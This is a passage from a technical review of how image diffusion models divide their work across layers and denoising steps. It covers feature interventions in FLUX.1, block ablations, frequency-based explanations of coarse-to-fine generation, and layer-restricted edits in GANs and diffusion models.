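| With three chosen by co-activation | 72.1% | 62.7% | 41.4% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 79.3% | 81.9% | 65.7% |

A vision-language model judged these pictures, and the table includes only those it judged red before the intervention (111, 83 and 99 pictures). A human annotator judged all 240 pictures from FLUX.1[schnell] and found the requested colour in 56.2 per cent when only the red feature was suppressed, and in 82.1 per cent when its companions in the graph were suppressed too. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, partly because 36.2 per cent of the pictures already had the requested colour with no intervention.

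The graph's advantage over co-activation is less certain. On FLUX.1[schnell], the annotator's figures were 82.1 per cent for the graph and 76.7 per cent for co-activation, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The graph's companions destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of pictures compared with 21.7 per cent for co-activation. But when the prompt asked for a blue strawberry, the graph's companions destroyed the strawberry every time, perhaps because its colour is part of what makes it recognisable.

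The gain from adding companion features matters more for the order of layers than how those features are chosen. A feature at block 10 tracks red regions, but much of what makes a stop sign red comes from earlier blocks and from the text stream. Finding a feature that matches a colour therefore doesn't show that it alone controls that colour.

### The same blocks at different denoising steps

Features in the same block can be active at different times, so depth alone doesn't determine when a feature has its effect. At block 6, the colour features peaked at steps 0 and 1 of the four, while the features for lines and edges peaked at steps 2 and 3. At block 18, the feature for the floor or table under a scene peaked at step 0.

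The sources of a feature's activity also change from step to step. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream features at every step and measured each stream's share of the total contribution. The image stream's share rose from 10.1 per cent at step 0 to 94.6 per cent at step 3. Some increase is inevitable, since the picture starts as pure noise. At comparable noise levels, the share rose from 22.1 to 93.9 per cent in FLUX.1[dev], but only from 8.5 to 63.9 per cent in SD3.5-medium.

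Suppressing the text-stream features for "cat" at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures. Doing the same at steps 2 and 3 removed it from none of the 36. Researchers testing what a text-stream feature causes can therefore miss its effect if they intervene too late.

### Removing blocks and muting the prompt

Other researchers change a whole block and see what happens to the picture. *Stable Flow*, an earlier editing method, bypassed each block in turn to find the ones most vital to forming the image, then used those blocks for editing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, went further and tested three changes, one block at a time:

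- removing the block
- setting its text input to zero
- doubling its text input

The study tested SD3.5-Large (38 blocks), FLUX.1[dev] and Qwen-Image on 633 prompts about colour, shape or spatial relationships, with five random starts per prompt. A vision-language model answered questions about whether each picture matched its prompt. The study also measured how similar the changed pictures were to the originals.

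Removing one of the first six blocks or one of the last blocks did the most damage, while removing a middle block usually had little effect. Block 18 of FLUX.1 was among the exceptions. If the numbering starts at zero, this is the last double-stream block, where Mazur and colleagues found layout features. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be important because it sits at the boundary between the two types of block.

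Zeroing a block's text input did more damage than removing the block, particularly in the first 20 or so blocks. Zeroing it in late blocks had less effect, especially on CLIP similarity. Li and colleagues conclude from this that earlier blocks render the core meaning of the prompt and late blocks refine details.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. If late blocks can work without the prompt, earlier blocks have probably already used most of it. But the experiment didn't measure edges or textures separately, so it doesn't show which details late blocks refine. Late blocks could matter because they convert the network's activations into a usable prediction.

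The results also show no sign of separate blocks for colour and shape. The curves across the blocks were similar for prompts about colour, shape and spatial relationships. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, by contrast, giving different prompts to the inner and outer layers could produce the shape of a lizard in the colour of a cube. Muting one block is a smaller change than switching the prompt for a whole group of layers, but the result is still evidence against a transformer having a block that handles only colour.

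*Semantic Routing* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the earlier view that, in diffusion transformers, shallow blocks form structure and deep ones add detail. It lets each of 24 blocks learn its own mixture of the text encoder's layers. Shallow and deep blocks learned different mixtures, and the model followed prompts somewhat better than one that gave every block the same average of those layers, scoring 79.07 against 76.82 on one benchmark. Blocks at different depths can evidently use different information from the prompt, but the results don't establish that the difference is between structure and detail.

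#### Changing only the position signal

A block's apparent role depends on which part of it researchers change. FLUX.1 encodes each patch's position by rotating the patch's query and key vectors in every attention layer. *FreeFlux* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed or shifted this position signal for the keys in one block at a time, across 250 original pictures, and measured how much each picture changed.

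They found no simple relationship between a block's depth and its reliance on position. Block 2 relied on it most. Removing the position signal there badly damaged the picture, and shifting it produced stripes. Block 0 relied on it least, and the same changes barely affected the picture. Yet block 0 is among the blocks whose complete removal does the most damage, so a block can be essential to the picture without relying much on where each patch is.

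### The object is determined early

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly where the model determines which object to draw. It studies Qwen-Image, which has 60 blocks, each with 24 attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel).

The researchers ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana", then copied the query, key and value vectors of selected heads from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attended most to the words of the prompt failed to produce a banana. Starting with those that attended least to them turned the apple into a banana after about 18 per cent of the heads. They then took roughly 270 of these influential heads and swapped them in groups:

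| Blocks, counted from 1 | Heads swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 89 | The object changes cleanly |
| 11 to 50 | 96 | Almost nothing changes |
| 51 to 60 | 85 | The object changes, with some distortion |

The three groups contain similar numbers of heads, so group size can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that early blocks set the object's identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine it. The evidence for an early role is fairly strong, because the early heads were enough to change the object in both directions. The claim about late blocks fits the result less well, because swapping their heads also replaced the object.

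Qwen-Image wraps the prompt in fixed formatting tokens before a language model encodes it. These tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the transformer. But when the researchers stopped them from attending to the image patches in the first two blocks, the object disappeared. Stopping them from attending to the prompt's words changed very little. The researchers concluded that the prompt's meaning enters the patches in the first block, and that the formatting tokens pick it up from the patches in the second.

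These experiments used a shortened version of the model and only one denoising step, so they can't show whether the blocks have the same roles at later steps. Swapping heads gave consistent results on two other models, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, but the comparison of early, middle and late blocks comes from Qwen-Image.

*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also suggests an early role for the prompt, in a model with 19 double-stream blocks. After mild disturbances to the first block, the pictures were still plausible but no longer consistently matched the prompt. The other 18 blocks were interchangeable, though the model needed them as a group.

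### Where object information is easiest to read

Probes give a different picture of the early blocks. *LayerSync* (2025) used linear probes for classification and segmentation on SiT, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. The probes performed better with depth, peaking before the final blocks. The paper divides the network into a first group of blocks for local features, a middle group for global features and a last group that converts the result back into a VAE code. Correlations between the blocks support this grouping, but they don't on their own show that the first group encodes local features. *Revelio*'s sparse features for DiT, another diffusion transformer, were also purest in the middle blocks.

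*RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) used attention maps to find the object that a phrase refers to. In the early blocks, each word's attention was spread almost evenly over the scene. From the middle blocks onwards, it began to concentrate on the right object. On Mochi, a video model, using the maps from all the blocks gave a score of 57.6. Excluding the maps from the earliest 60 per cent of blocks did not change the score, but excluding 70 per cent lowered it to 56.3 and excluding 80 per cent lowered it to 54.3.

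Mochi's early blocks still ran, and the researchers only left their attention maps out of the average, so the result doesn't show that Mochi could do without those blocks. The result also doesn't transfer directly to FLUX.1, where Mazur and colleagues found clear object features about a fifth of the way through. The models differ, and attention from a word to a patch is a different measurement from the activity of a feature at that patch.

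*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a 12-block model that works directly on pixels, without a VAE. Researchers gave it extra tokens, called registers, to store information about the picture. The registers helped when they were added at the fifth block, but using them in all 12 blocks performed about the same as having none. The paper suggests that early blocks have too little semantic structure to store. If so, a VAE isn't why object information appears late.

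#### Is this a move from coarse to fine?

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, question the usual explanation for the rise and fall, which assumes that activations go from coarse to fine and that a probe does best where the level of detail suits its task. They argue that there is little evidence for this in transformers, which have no changes in resolution to force such an order.

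Their main test takes a point on an object in one photograph, such as a dog's ear, and uses the network's activations to find the matching point in another. The score rises and then falls with depth. They divide this curve into three phases:

1. **Preparation.** The network separates information about the noise from information about the clean picture and stores both for later.
2. **Rising.** It builds an abstract representation of the picture, which makes matching points easier to find.
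3. **Descent.** It combines that representation with the stored information to make its prediction.

In the last phase, the abstract representation remains in the residual stream, but new information for the prediction increasingly obscures it. A falling matching score therefore doesn't mean the network has discarded the object. Two other measurements fit this account. A linear model predicted the clean VAE code more and more accurately from deeper layers, but it predicted the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network, best at about the depth where the matching score peaked.

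The depth at which object information is most readable also depends on whether the model is trained to predict the noise, the clean picture or the difference between them. Meng and colleagues used nearly the same transformer for all three and found that predicting the difference led to a longer preparation phase than predicting either the noise or the picture.

### What features respond to and what removal breaks

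The feature studies measure what is active when a picture contains an edge or an object, while the removal studies test how the rest of the network depends on a block. An early block can pass on the information that the prompt describes a cat while the picture is still mostly noise. No feature has to follow the cat's outline at that point, so features for its eyes can appear several blocks later.

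In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues found image features for layout at block 18, but they could move objects by changing text features at block 7. For prompts that placed a red object on the left, they suppressed the features for "left" and strengthened those for "right". The red object moved to the right half of the picture in 85 per cent of 80 cases. The text stream therefore influences layout at least 11 blocks before the block where they showed image features for layout.

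The middle blocks, by contrast, can be rich in object features, yet removing one often does little damage. The residual stream still contains what earlier blocks added, and neighbouring blocks may supply similar information, as with the two reflection features. A small effect from removing one block is therefore weak evidence that it has no role in drawing objects.

Meng and colleagues produced both kinds of mismatch in one model. Setting the MLP outputs to zero throughout the preparation phase raised the prediction error from 0.3852 to 0.4176, but it also made matching points between photographs slightly easier, apparently because the stored information had been interfering. Doing the same to an equal number of blocks in the rising phase raised the error to 0.4255 and made matching worse. The early MLPs were therefore important for the prediction even though their output made the object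 harder to read.

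## How much of the order comes from the denoising step instead of the layer?

In diffusion models, much of the order from large structure to fine detail comes from the denoising steps. Layout forms in the first few steps, style is easiest to change in the middle, and the last steps mostly affect texture. Layers still differ within a single step, but the whole network runs at every step, so a finding about one layer holds only for the steps at which researchers measured it.

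FLUX.1[schnell] runs its 57 blocks four times, so a feature could be active at any of 228 combinations of block and step. Mazur and colleagues found that in block 6, colour features peak at early steps and edge features at late ones. Block 6 could therefore look like a colour block at the first step and an edge block at the last.

"Early step" here means one near the start of generation, when the picture is mostly noise. Many papers count the other way, because their time t measures the amount of noise. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan, 2026) places object parts at "earlier timesteps" and whole objects at "later stages", although generation runs from later timesteps to earlier ones. EPFL's *A hidden hierarchy in AI image generation* also seems to use "early stages" for low noise levels, which come last in generation.

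### Why large structures come first

Photographs have much more power at low spatial frequencies, which describe large shapes, than at high ones, which describe fine detail. In *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, Dieleman (2024) averaged the spectra of a set of photographs and found that power fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f²·⁴⁵. The exponent is often closer to 2. The noise in a diffusion model has equal power at all frequencies.

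A noisy picture is a weighted sum of the clean picture and the noise, with ᾱₜ setting how much of the picture remains. Splitting a sum into frequencies gives the same result as splitting each part and adding them up, so the picture and the noise can be compared one frequency at a time. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNRₜ(f) = ᾱₜ · P(f) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

where P(f) is the clean picture's power at frequency f, in units that give the noise a power of 1. Suppose that P(f) = C/f², and count a frequency as visible if its ratio is at least 1. The highest visible frequency is then

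f_max = √(C · ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ))

Here is an invented example with C = 10,000 and a picture 256 pixels wide:

| ᾱₜ | ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) | Highest visible frequency | Width of one repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | About 10 repeats | About 25 pixels |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 50 repeats | About 5 pixels |

At the noisier level, a pattern that repeats 50 times has a ratio of 0.04, so the noise is about 25 times as strong as the pattern. At this stage the network might be able to place a sofa, but it has almost no evidence about the weave of the fabric. As the noise falls, the network can add finer patterns that fit the coarse ones already there.

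Dieleman cautions that this is true only on average. The spectrum of a single photograph is irregular, the threshold of 1 is arbitrary, and neither picture nor noise clearly dominates across a wide range of frequencies. The order also depends on the data. In sound recordings, power doesn't fall steadily with frequency, so the same noise would hide frequencies in a different order.

The calculation is for pixels, but Stable Diffusion denoises a VAE code, whose spectrum may differ. Still, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that text-to-image models recover low frequencies before high ones.

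#### Removing the order by changing the noise

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested this explanation by training U-Nets with noise whose spectrum matched that of the training pictures. The signal-to-noise ratio was then the same at every frequency, and the models generated coarse and fine structure at the same time. These are the FIDs after 1,000 steps, where lower is better, using the better of two noise schedules for each type of noise:

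| Training pictures | Ordinary noise | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (32 pixels wide) | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| Faces (64 pixels) | 6.59 | 8.56 |
| Churches (128 pixels) | 20.09 | 19.80 |

Image quality was about the same on two collections and somewhat worse on faces. The experiment is strong evidence that the order across denoising steps comes from the noise, because a U-Net has coarse and fine grids whichever noise it trains on, and those grids alone didn't make it generate large structures first. The experiment compared outputs rather than layers, so the inner layers may still have specialised in layout.

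Ordinary noise may also make fine detail less accurate. A simple classifier given only two statistics of each picture's highest frequencies distinguished generated pictures from real ones about 65 per cent of the time with ordinary noise, but only 52 per cent with matched noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Reading depth and foreground from a noisy picture

Frequencies explain why large shapes appear first, but they don't explain when the network represents a scene. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents two properties: which pixels belong to the main foreground object, and how far away each part of the scene is. They trained a separate linear probe for each property at each of 16 self-attention layers and 15 denoising steps. They used existing vision networks to label the finished pictures, 246 for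 training and 371 for testing.

The foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two 100-pixel masks that share 50 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33. The depth score is an error, so lower is better.

| Where the probe read | Foreground (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
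| U-Net, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| U-Net with random weights, step 15 (best layer) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Almost all of the probe's improvement came in the first five denoising steps. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2. In another, it recovered the depth of a hotel room at step 5, while an ordinary depth estimator failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. At step 5, a linear probe could barely find this information in the VAE's own layer, which suggests that the U-Net computes it.

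Results also differed between layers. In early steps, self-attention layers in the decoder gave better results than those in the encoder. At the last step, the depth errors on 16 by 16 grids were 0.56 and 0.52 in the encoder and 0.47, 0.49 and 0.52 in the decoder, so grid size can't explain the difference. The bottleneck had an error of 0.59, perhaps partly because its grid is only 8 by 8. Convolutional layers generally did worse than self-attention layers.

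#### Moving the object

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They then adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted mask, and let the model finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. They did this with five different shifts for each test picture.

The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object was 0.69 in the new picture, compared with 0.46 in the original. In a similar test on depth, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63. Both results are decent evidence that these representations affect the picture.

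Changing the first five denoising steps was enough to move an object, and changing the first three was enough to alter the depth. Changing more steps added almost nothing. The researchers changed many layers at once (for depth, all the self-attention layers), so the test is better evidence of when the model sets the layout than of which layer sets it.

### Which edits work at which step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used sparse features to study how the picture develops over Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They chose three blocks, one late in the encoder, one in the bottleneck and one early in the decoder. For each block, they trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, at the first, middle and last steps.

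They labelled a feature with an object's name if its active area overlapped that object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. For 5,000 new prompts, they then used the labels of the active features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear.

At the first step, features in the bottleneck predicted the objects' final positions with a mean IoU of about 0.26. Two masks of equal size with this score share about 41 per cent of their area. The prediction was therefore rough, but the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy levelled off by the middle step, although the features kept becoming more specific. In one picture of a church, the mask predicted at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because other features now represented them.

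The researchers then edited features in the bottleneck. In one test, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they strengthened features for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings across the whole picture, and counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept. LPIPS estimates how different the edited picture looks from the original.

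| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Mean gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and late results for style, but its table gives them as above.)

Edits made late in denoising had no useful effect on position, since they put the object in the correct quarter of the image no more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. Early style edits changed the image most, but they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and mostly kept the layout, while late ones altered only minor textures.

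The success rates for style are inflated because any increase in similarity counts as a success, so an edit that changed the score at random would succeed about half the time. The average gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle as at either end.

In the test of position, Tinaz and colleagues used an edit strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, so weaker edits could explain part of the drop from 80 to 35 per cent. It is still plausible that position is set early, because Chen and colleagues also report that later changes can't effectively move an object.

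Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early edits had to be strong because the skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. This could also explain why Schaerf and colleagues saw almost no change when they swapped the bottleneck's activations in Stable Diffusion.

#### Different timing within one picture

The best denoising step for finding an object can vary between locations in a picture. Nakhli and colleagues combined Stable Diffusion's attention maps with features from its encoder to measure which parts of a picture the model treats as similar. For a point on a truck's tyre, this measure grouped the point with the whole truck and a nearby building at noisy steps, and with the wheels at nearly clean steps.

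The grouping changed at different steps for different points, even points on similar things. Nakhli and colleagues therefore chose a separate step for each location, and their system divided pictures into objects better than earlier methods that also needed no extra training. Some of that improvement may come from its new way of combining features.

### When a leopard becomes a wolf

The changes so far are mostly gradual, but an object's class can change abruptly. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added a controlled amount of noise to photographs and had a diffusion model denoise them. The model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but received no prompt or class label.

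With little noise, a leopard remained a leopard and only details such as its eyes changed. With more noise, it became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, a sofa's armrests took on the shape of a car's headlights.

The researchers ran 10,000 original images and their new versions through an image classifier and compared the activations at each layer. Similarity at the classifier's output, which reflects the class, dropped sharply at about half of the maximum noising time, while similarity in the early layers fell smoothly. At noising times past this drop, the images were most similar in the early layers, which suggests that the new object often reused details of the old one. Other classifiers gave the same pattern.

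In this study, "low-level" covers eyes, ears and paws as well as edges and colours, so the result is partly about whole objects and their parts.

#### A tree of features

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the abrupt change using artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model. Each example is a tree in which the class at the top produces s parts, each part produces s smaller parts, and so on down to the visible symbols. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol can produce any of m combinations of parts. These combinations are chosen at random when the rules are set up, and no two symbols share one.

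Because the rules are known, an algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the best possible reconstruction of a noisy example. It passes probabilities up the tree from the visible symbols and back down from the class. Let p be the average probability of the correct symbol at one level. On the way up, the probability at the next level is approximately

p′ = [pˢ + f · k · (1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f · (1 − pˢ)]

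Here f = m/vˢ⁻¹ is the share of all possible combinations that the rules allow, and k = (m − 1)/(mv − 1). One of the paper's settings has 32 symbols, eight combinations for each, two parts per combination and ten levels. This makes f = 0.25 and k about 0.027. Applying the formula repeatedly to two starting values gives:

| Level | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symbols | 0.35 | 0.25 |
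| 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 10 (class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A small difference in noise at the bottom level determines whether the class is almost certain or no better than a guess among 32. Only a quarter of all pairs of symbols are allowed, so errors can be corrected from neighbouring symbols when there is less noise, but they multiply from level to level when there is more. The probability of a visible symbol changes smoothly because it doesn't go through this repeated amplification. The same symbol can also occur under many classes, so it can stay the same when the class changes.

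This explains the pattern well, but real photographs don't follow a known tree of rules. The evidence that photographs have a similar structure is that the curves look alike. A seven-layer classifier trained on the artificial data also produced the same pattern across its layers as the classifiers for photographs.

#### Why frequencies aren't the whole explanation

Sclocchi and colleagues disagree with an earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which reported that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. A black spot on a butterfly's wing can be small compared with the butterfly but much coarser than a hair, so it may survive noise that hides the finest detail. The frequency argument therefore may not support Ho and colleagues, although it seems to.

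A follow-up gives better evidence that something besides frequency is involved. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, divided pictures into 49 patches and measured which patches changed together after noising and denoising. Their measure is

χ(t) = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ(t) / Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ(t)

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the changes in patches i and j. If all patches changed independently, χ would be 1. If they changed in perfectly matched groups of four, it would be 4.

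Across 344 photographs with 128 runs each, χ peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of the maximum noising time, which the researchers identify with the change of class. They also analysed random patterns with a photograph-like spectrum but no hierarchy. In those patterns, the regions that changed together kept growing until the noise reached its maximum, so the spectrum alone doesn't produce the earlier peak. The researchers describe the frequency and hierarchy explanations as complementary.

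None of this shows at which layer of the generator the class changes, because the layers that Sclocchi and colleagues compared belong to separate classifiers.

### Varying the layer and the step together

The effects of layer and denoising step on where information is easiest to read can be separated fairly well. Meng and colleagues repeated their point-matching test on one diffusion transformer at several noise levels. The curve of accuracy against depth had nearly the same shape at every level, and only the height of its peak changed. The step therefore had little effect on which layer was best, but much more on the quality of the information in that layer.

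In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the step also seems to matter more than the layer for layout. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from each of the three blocks they tested, even at the first step, and found no strong specialisation among them. Predictions were generally most accurate from the decoder block and least accurate from the bottleneck, which they attribute to the bottleneck's coarser grid. Chen and colleagues tested many more layers and steps, and found information about depth and foreground in both halves of the network.

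Objects and fine distinctions are harder to separate this way. *Revelio* varied both the block and the noise level, and found pet breeds easiest to recognise in nearly clean pictures. A block tested only on noisy pictures could therefore appear to lack information that it represents a few steps later.

It is also hard to tell whether a feature stays in the same layer throughout generation. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each step, so a "cartoon" feature at one step has no exact counterpart at another, and they had to match features by the similarity of their labels. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) instead tracks each patch's activations through all the steps of a diffusion transformer. Patches showing corresponding object parts tend to follow similar paths, which contain information that is difficult to recover from any single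 step.

The causal evidence is less complete, because Tinaz and colleagues edited only the bottleneck, and Chen and colleagues changed groups of layers during the first few steps. A full test would make the same edit, at a comparable strength, in each layer at each step. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a late edit fails because the model has already fixed the layout or because the edit would have worked better in another layer.

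## How far can the order of layers be relied on to separate kinds of variation?

The order of layers is a useful guide to editing a model that researchers have already tested, but not a new one. To rely on it, a user would need layers to be both consistent and selective. A layer is consistent if it controls the same kind of variation across different pictures, training datasets and models. It is selective if editing it changes one kind of variation, such as colour, and leaves the others alone. Several editing methods show that layers can be fairly selective. The evidence for consistency is weaker and mostly limited to families of closely related models.

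### Limiting an edit to some of a GAN's layers

StyleGAN allows a direct test of selectivity because researchers can change the code at some layers only. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for useful edits without any labels. They drew random codes, computed StyleGAN's intermediate code w for each, and found the main directions of w with principal component analysis. An edit is then

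w′ = w + Vx

where the columns of V are the directions and x sets how far to move along each one.

Restricting a direction to certain layers removed some of its side effects. The second direction for faces turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender when applied at every layer, but gave a fairly pure rotation when applied only at layers 0 to 2. Another direction changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but mostly just lighting when limited to layers 5 to 17.

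Part of the separation between pose and appearance is already in the code, before anyone chooses layers. In a test on cats, the researchers kept the first eight of the code's 512 coordinates fixed and randomised the rest. Pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. Eight randomly chosen directions gave no such separation.

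The method also worked on BigGAN, whose training didn't include style mixing. Changing the code at its later layers altered style more than layout, but Härkönen and colleagues judged BigGAN's controls more entangled than StyleGAN's.

Restricting an edit to certain layers did not remove every side effect. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car put it in woods or on a city street. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The researchers suggest that these features occur together in the training photographs. Some combinations were also impossible. The edit that added wrinkles to adults, for example, did almost nothing to a child's face. Choosing different layers probably can't fix this, because the training photographs include few or no wrinkled children.

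### Separating content from style in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no style input for each layer, so researchers often train a few layers instead. The usual tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small correction to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 64, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of a million.

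*Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues, 2024) trains such corrections on a single picture, in just two blocks of SDXL. One block's correction captures the content and the other's the style, so a user can combine the content of one picture with the style of another. The researchers chose the two blocks by comparing six candidates using 400 pairs of prompts. They scored the pictures with CLIP and used colour as a stand-in for style because CLIP's scores are more reliable for colour.

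Later methods build on this split, which suggests that it is useful, but they also report that it leaks:

- *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls the split coarse and reports that B-LoRA can't recover the subject of a stylised picture in its ordinary appearance. The supplement to *UnZipLoRA* (2025) adds that one content block is enough for simple pictures but not for finely detailed ones.
- *ConsisLoRA* (2025) found that content leaks into the style block when both blocks train together. It trains the content block first, then trains the style block while keeping the content block fixed.
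- *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) still uses SDXL-style blocks for content and style, but discards the content block's correction when it takes the style from a picture. Including it would bring back that picture's subject.

The blocks evidently have strong preferences, but what each one learns also depends on the training procedure.

#### The split in FLUX

The cleanest separation comes from a transformer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, gave some of the 57 blocks of FLUX a second prompt and checked whether the picture followed it. One set of prompts changed the object and the other changed its colour. Each percentage covers 100 pictures, and the blocks count from 1:

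| Blocks that received the second prompt | New object appeared | New colour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 to 29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 to 57 | 0% | 95% |

Here the object comes before the colour, as in a GAN, although features in the first third of FLUX.1 appear in nearly the reverse order. Both results can be correct, because a feature for red regions can be active in an early block even if a later block can still change the colour.

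The first row seems to conflict with other researchers' tests, in which muting the prompt in single early blocks caused severe damage. But when only blocks 1 to 19 receive the new prompt, the other 38 still receive the old one, which may override the new one. So the test doesn't show that the early blocks have no role in drawing the object. It also covers only simple, single-object prompts, and its "style" is only colour.

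The blocks separated content from style less cleanly when Yang and colleagues trained corrections on real pictures. Using only the content blocks lost some of the subject's identity and structure. Adding the corrections from blocks 30, 31 and 32 restored more of the subject but also brought in more of the style. They therefore restricted training in blocks 30 and 31. Leaving those two blocks untrained lowered similarity to the original content from 0.784 to 0.709 and to the original style from 0.370 to 0.337, so these blocks seem to contribute to both.

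In a comparison on 40 pictures, a vision-language model chose the full method as best at preserving content in 67.5 per cent of cases, ordinary LoRA training on FLUX in 17.5 per cent, *UnZipLoRA* in 15 per cent and B-LoRA in none. The last two methods use SDXL, an older model, so their low scores are only partly due to how they divide the layers. Ordinary LoRA is a fairer comparison, and the full method's gain over it in content similarity was modest, from 0.756 to 0.808.

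### Do different models use the same layers?

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for objects, artistic style, colour and action in Stable Diffusion. They used causal tracing, a method from research on language models:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activations.
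2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer follows the prompt.
3. Run the damaged version again, but restore one layer's saved activations at every denoising step.
4. Use CLIP to measure how much better the picture now matches the prompt.

The last step gives the layer's indirect effect:

effect = |CLIP(restored picture, prompt) − CLIP(damaged picture, prompt)|

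If the damaged picture scores 0.18 and restoring a layer raises this to 0.26, the effect is 0.08.

Many layers of the U-Net could restore each attribute, with more of them in the decoder than in the encoder or bottleneck. A few layers were specific to certain attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or action, while the cross-attention layer in the bottleneck restored only action. The style result fits poorly with a simple hierarchy, since that layer is at the very start of the network. It also complicates the view that self-attention mainly handles layout and cross-attention brings in the meaning of the prompt, which *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) draws from earlier work.

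In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, could restore the picture. This was true of all four attributes, so the layer where the model's knowledge was easiest to locate didn't separate objects from colours.

#### Switching the prompt in a few layers

In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that these results don't carry over to newer models. They found no single text-encoder layer of this kind in SDXL or DeepFloyd. In the U-Nets, about 5 per cent of SDXL's layers could restore an attribute, and no DeepFloyd layer had a strong effect.

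They then tried a different test. They gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a painting" instead of "Van Gogh", and looked for the smallest group that removed it. "Facts" here are things like who the British monarch is. The numbers show where each controlling group starts:

| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
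| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | Layer 15 | Layer 45 | Layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

Separate layers control objects and style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but in Stable Diffusion 2.1 the layers for both start at the same layer number. Location can differ even between two facts of the same kind. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers start at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

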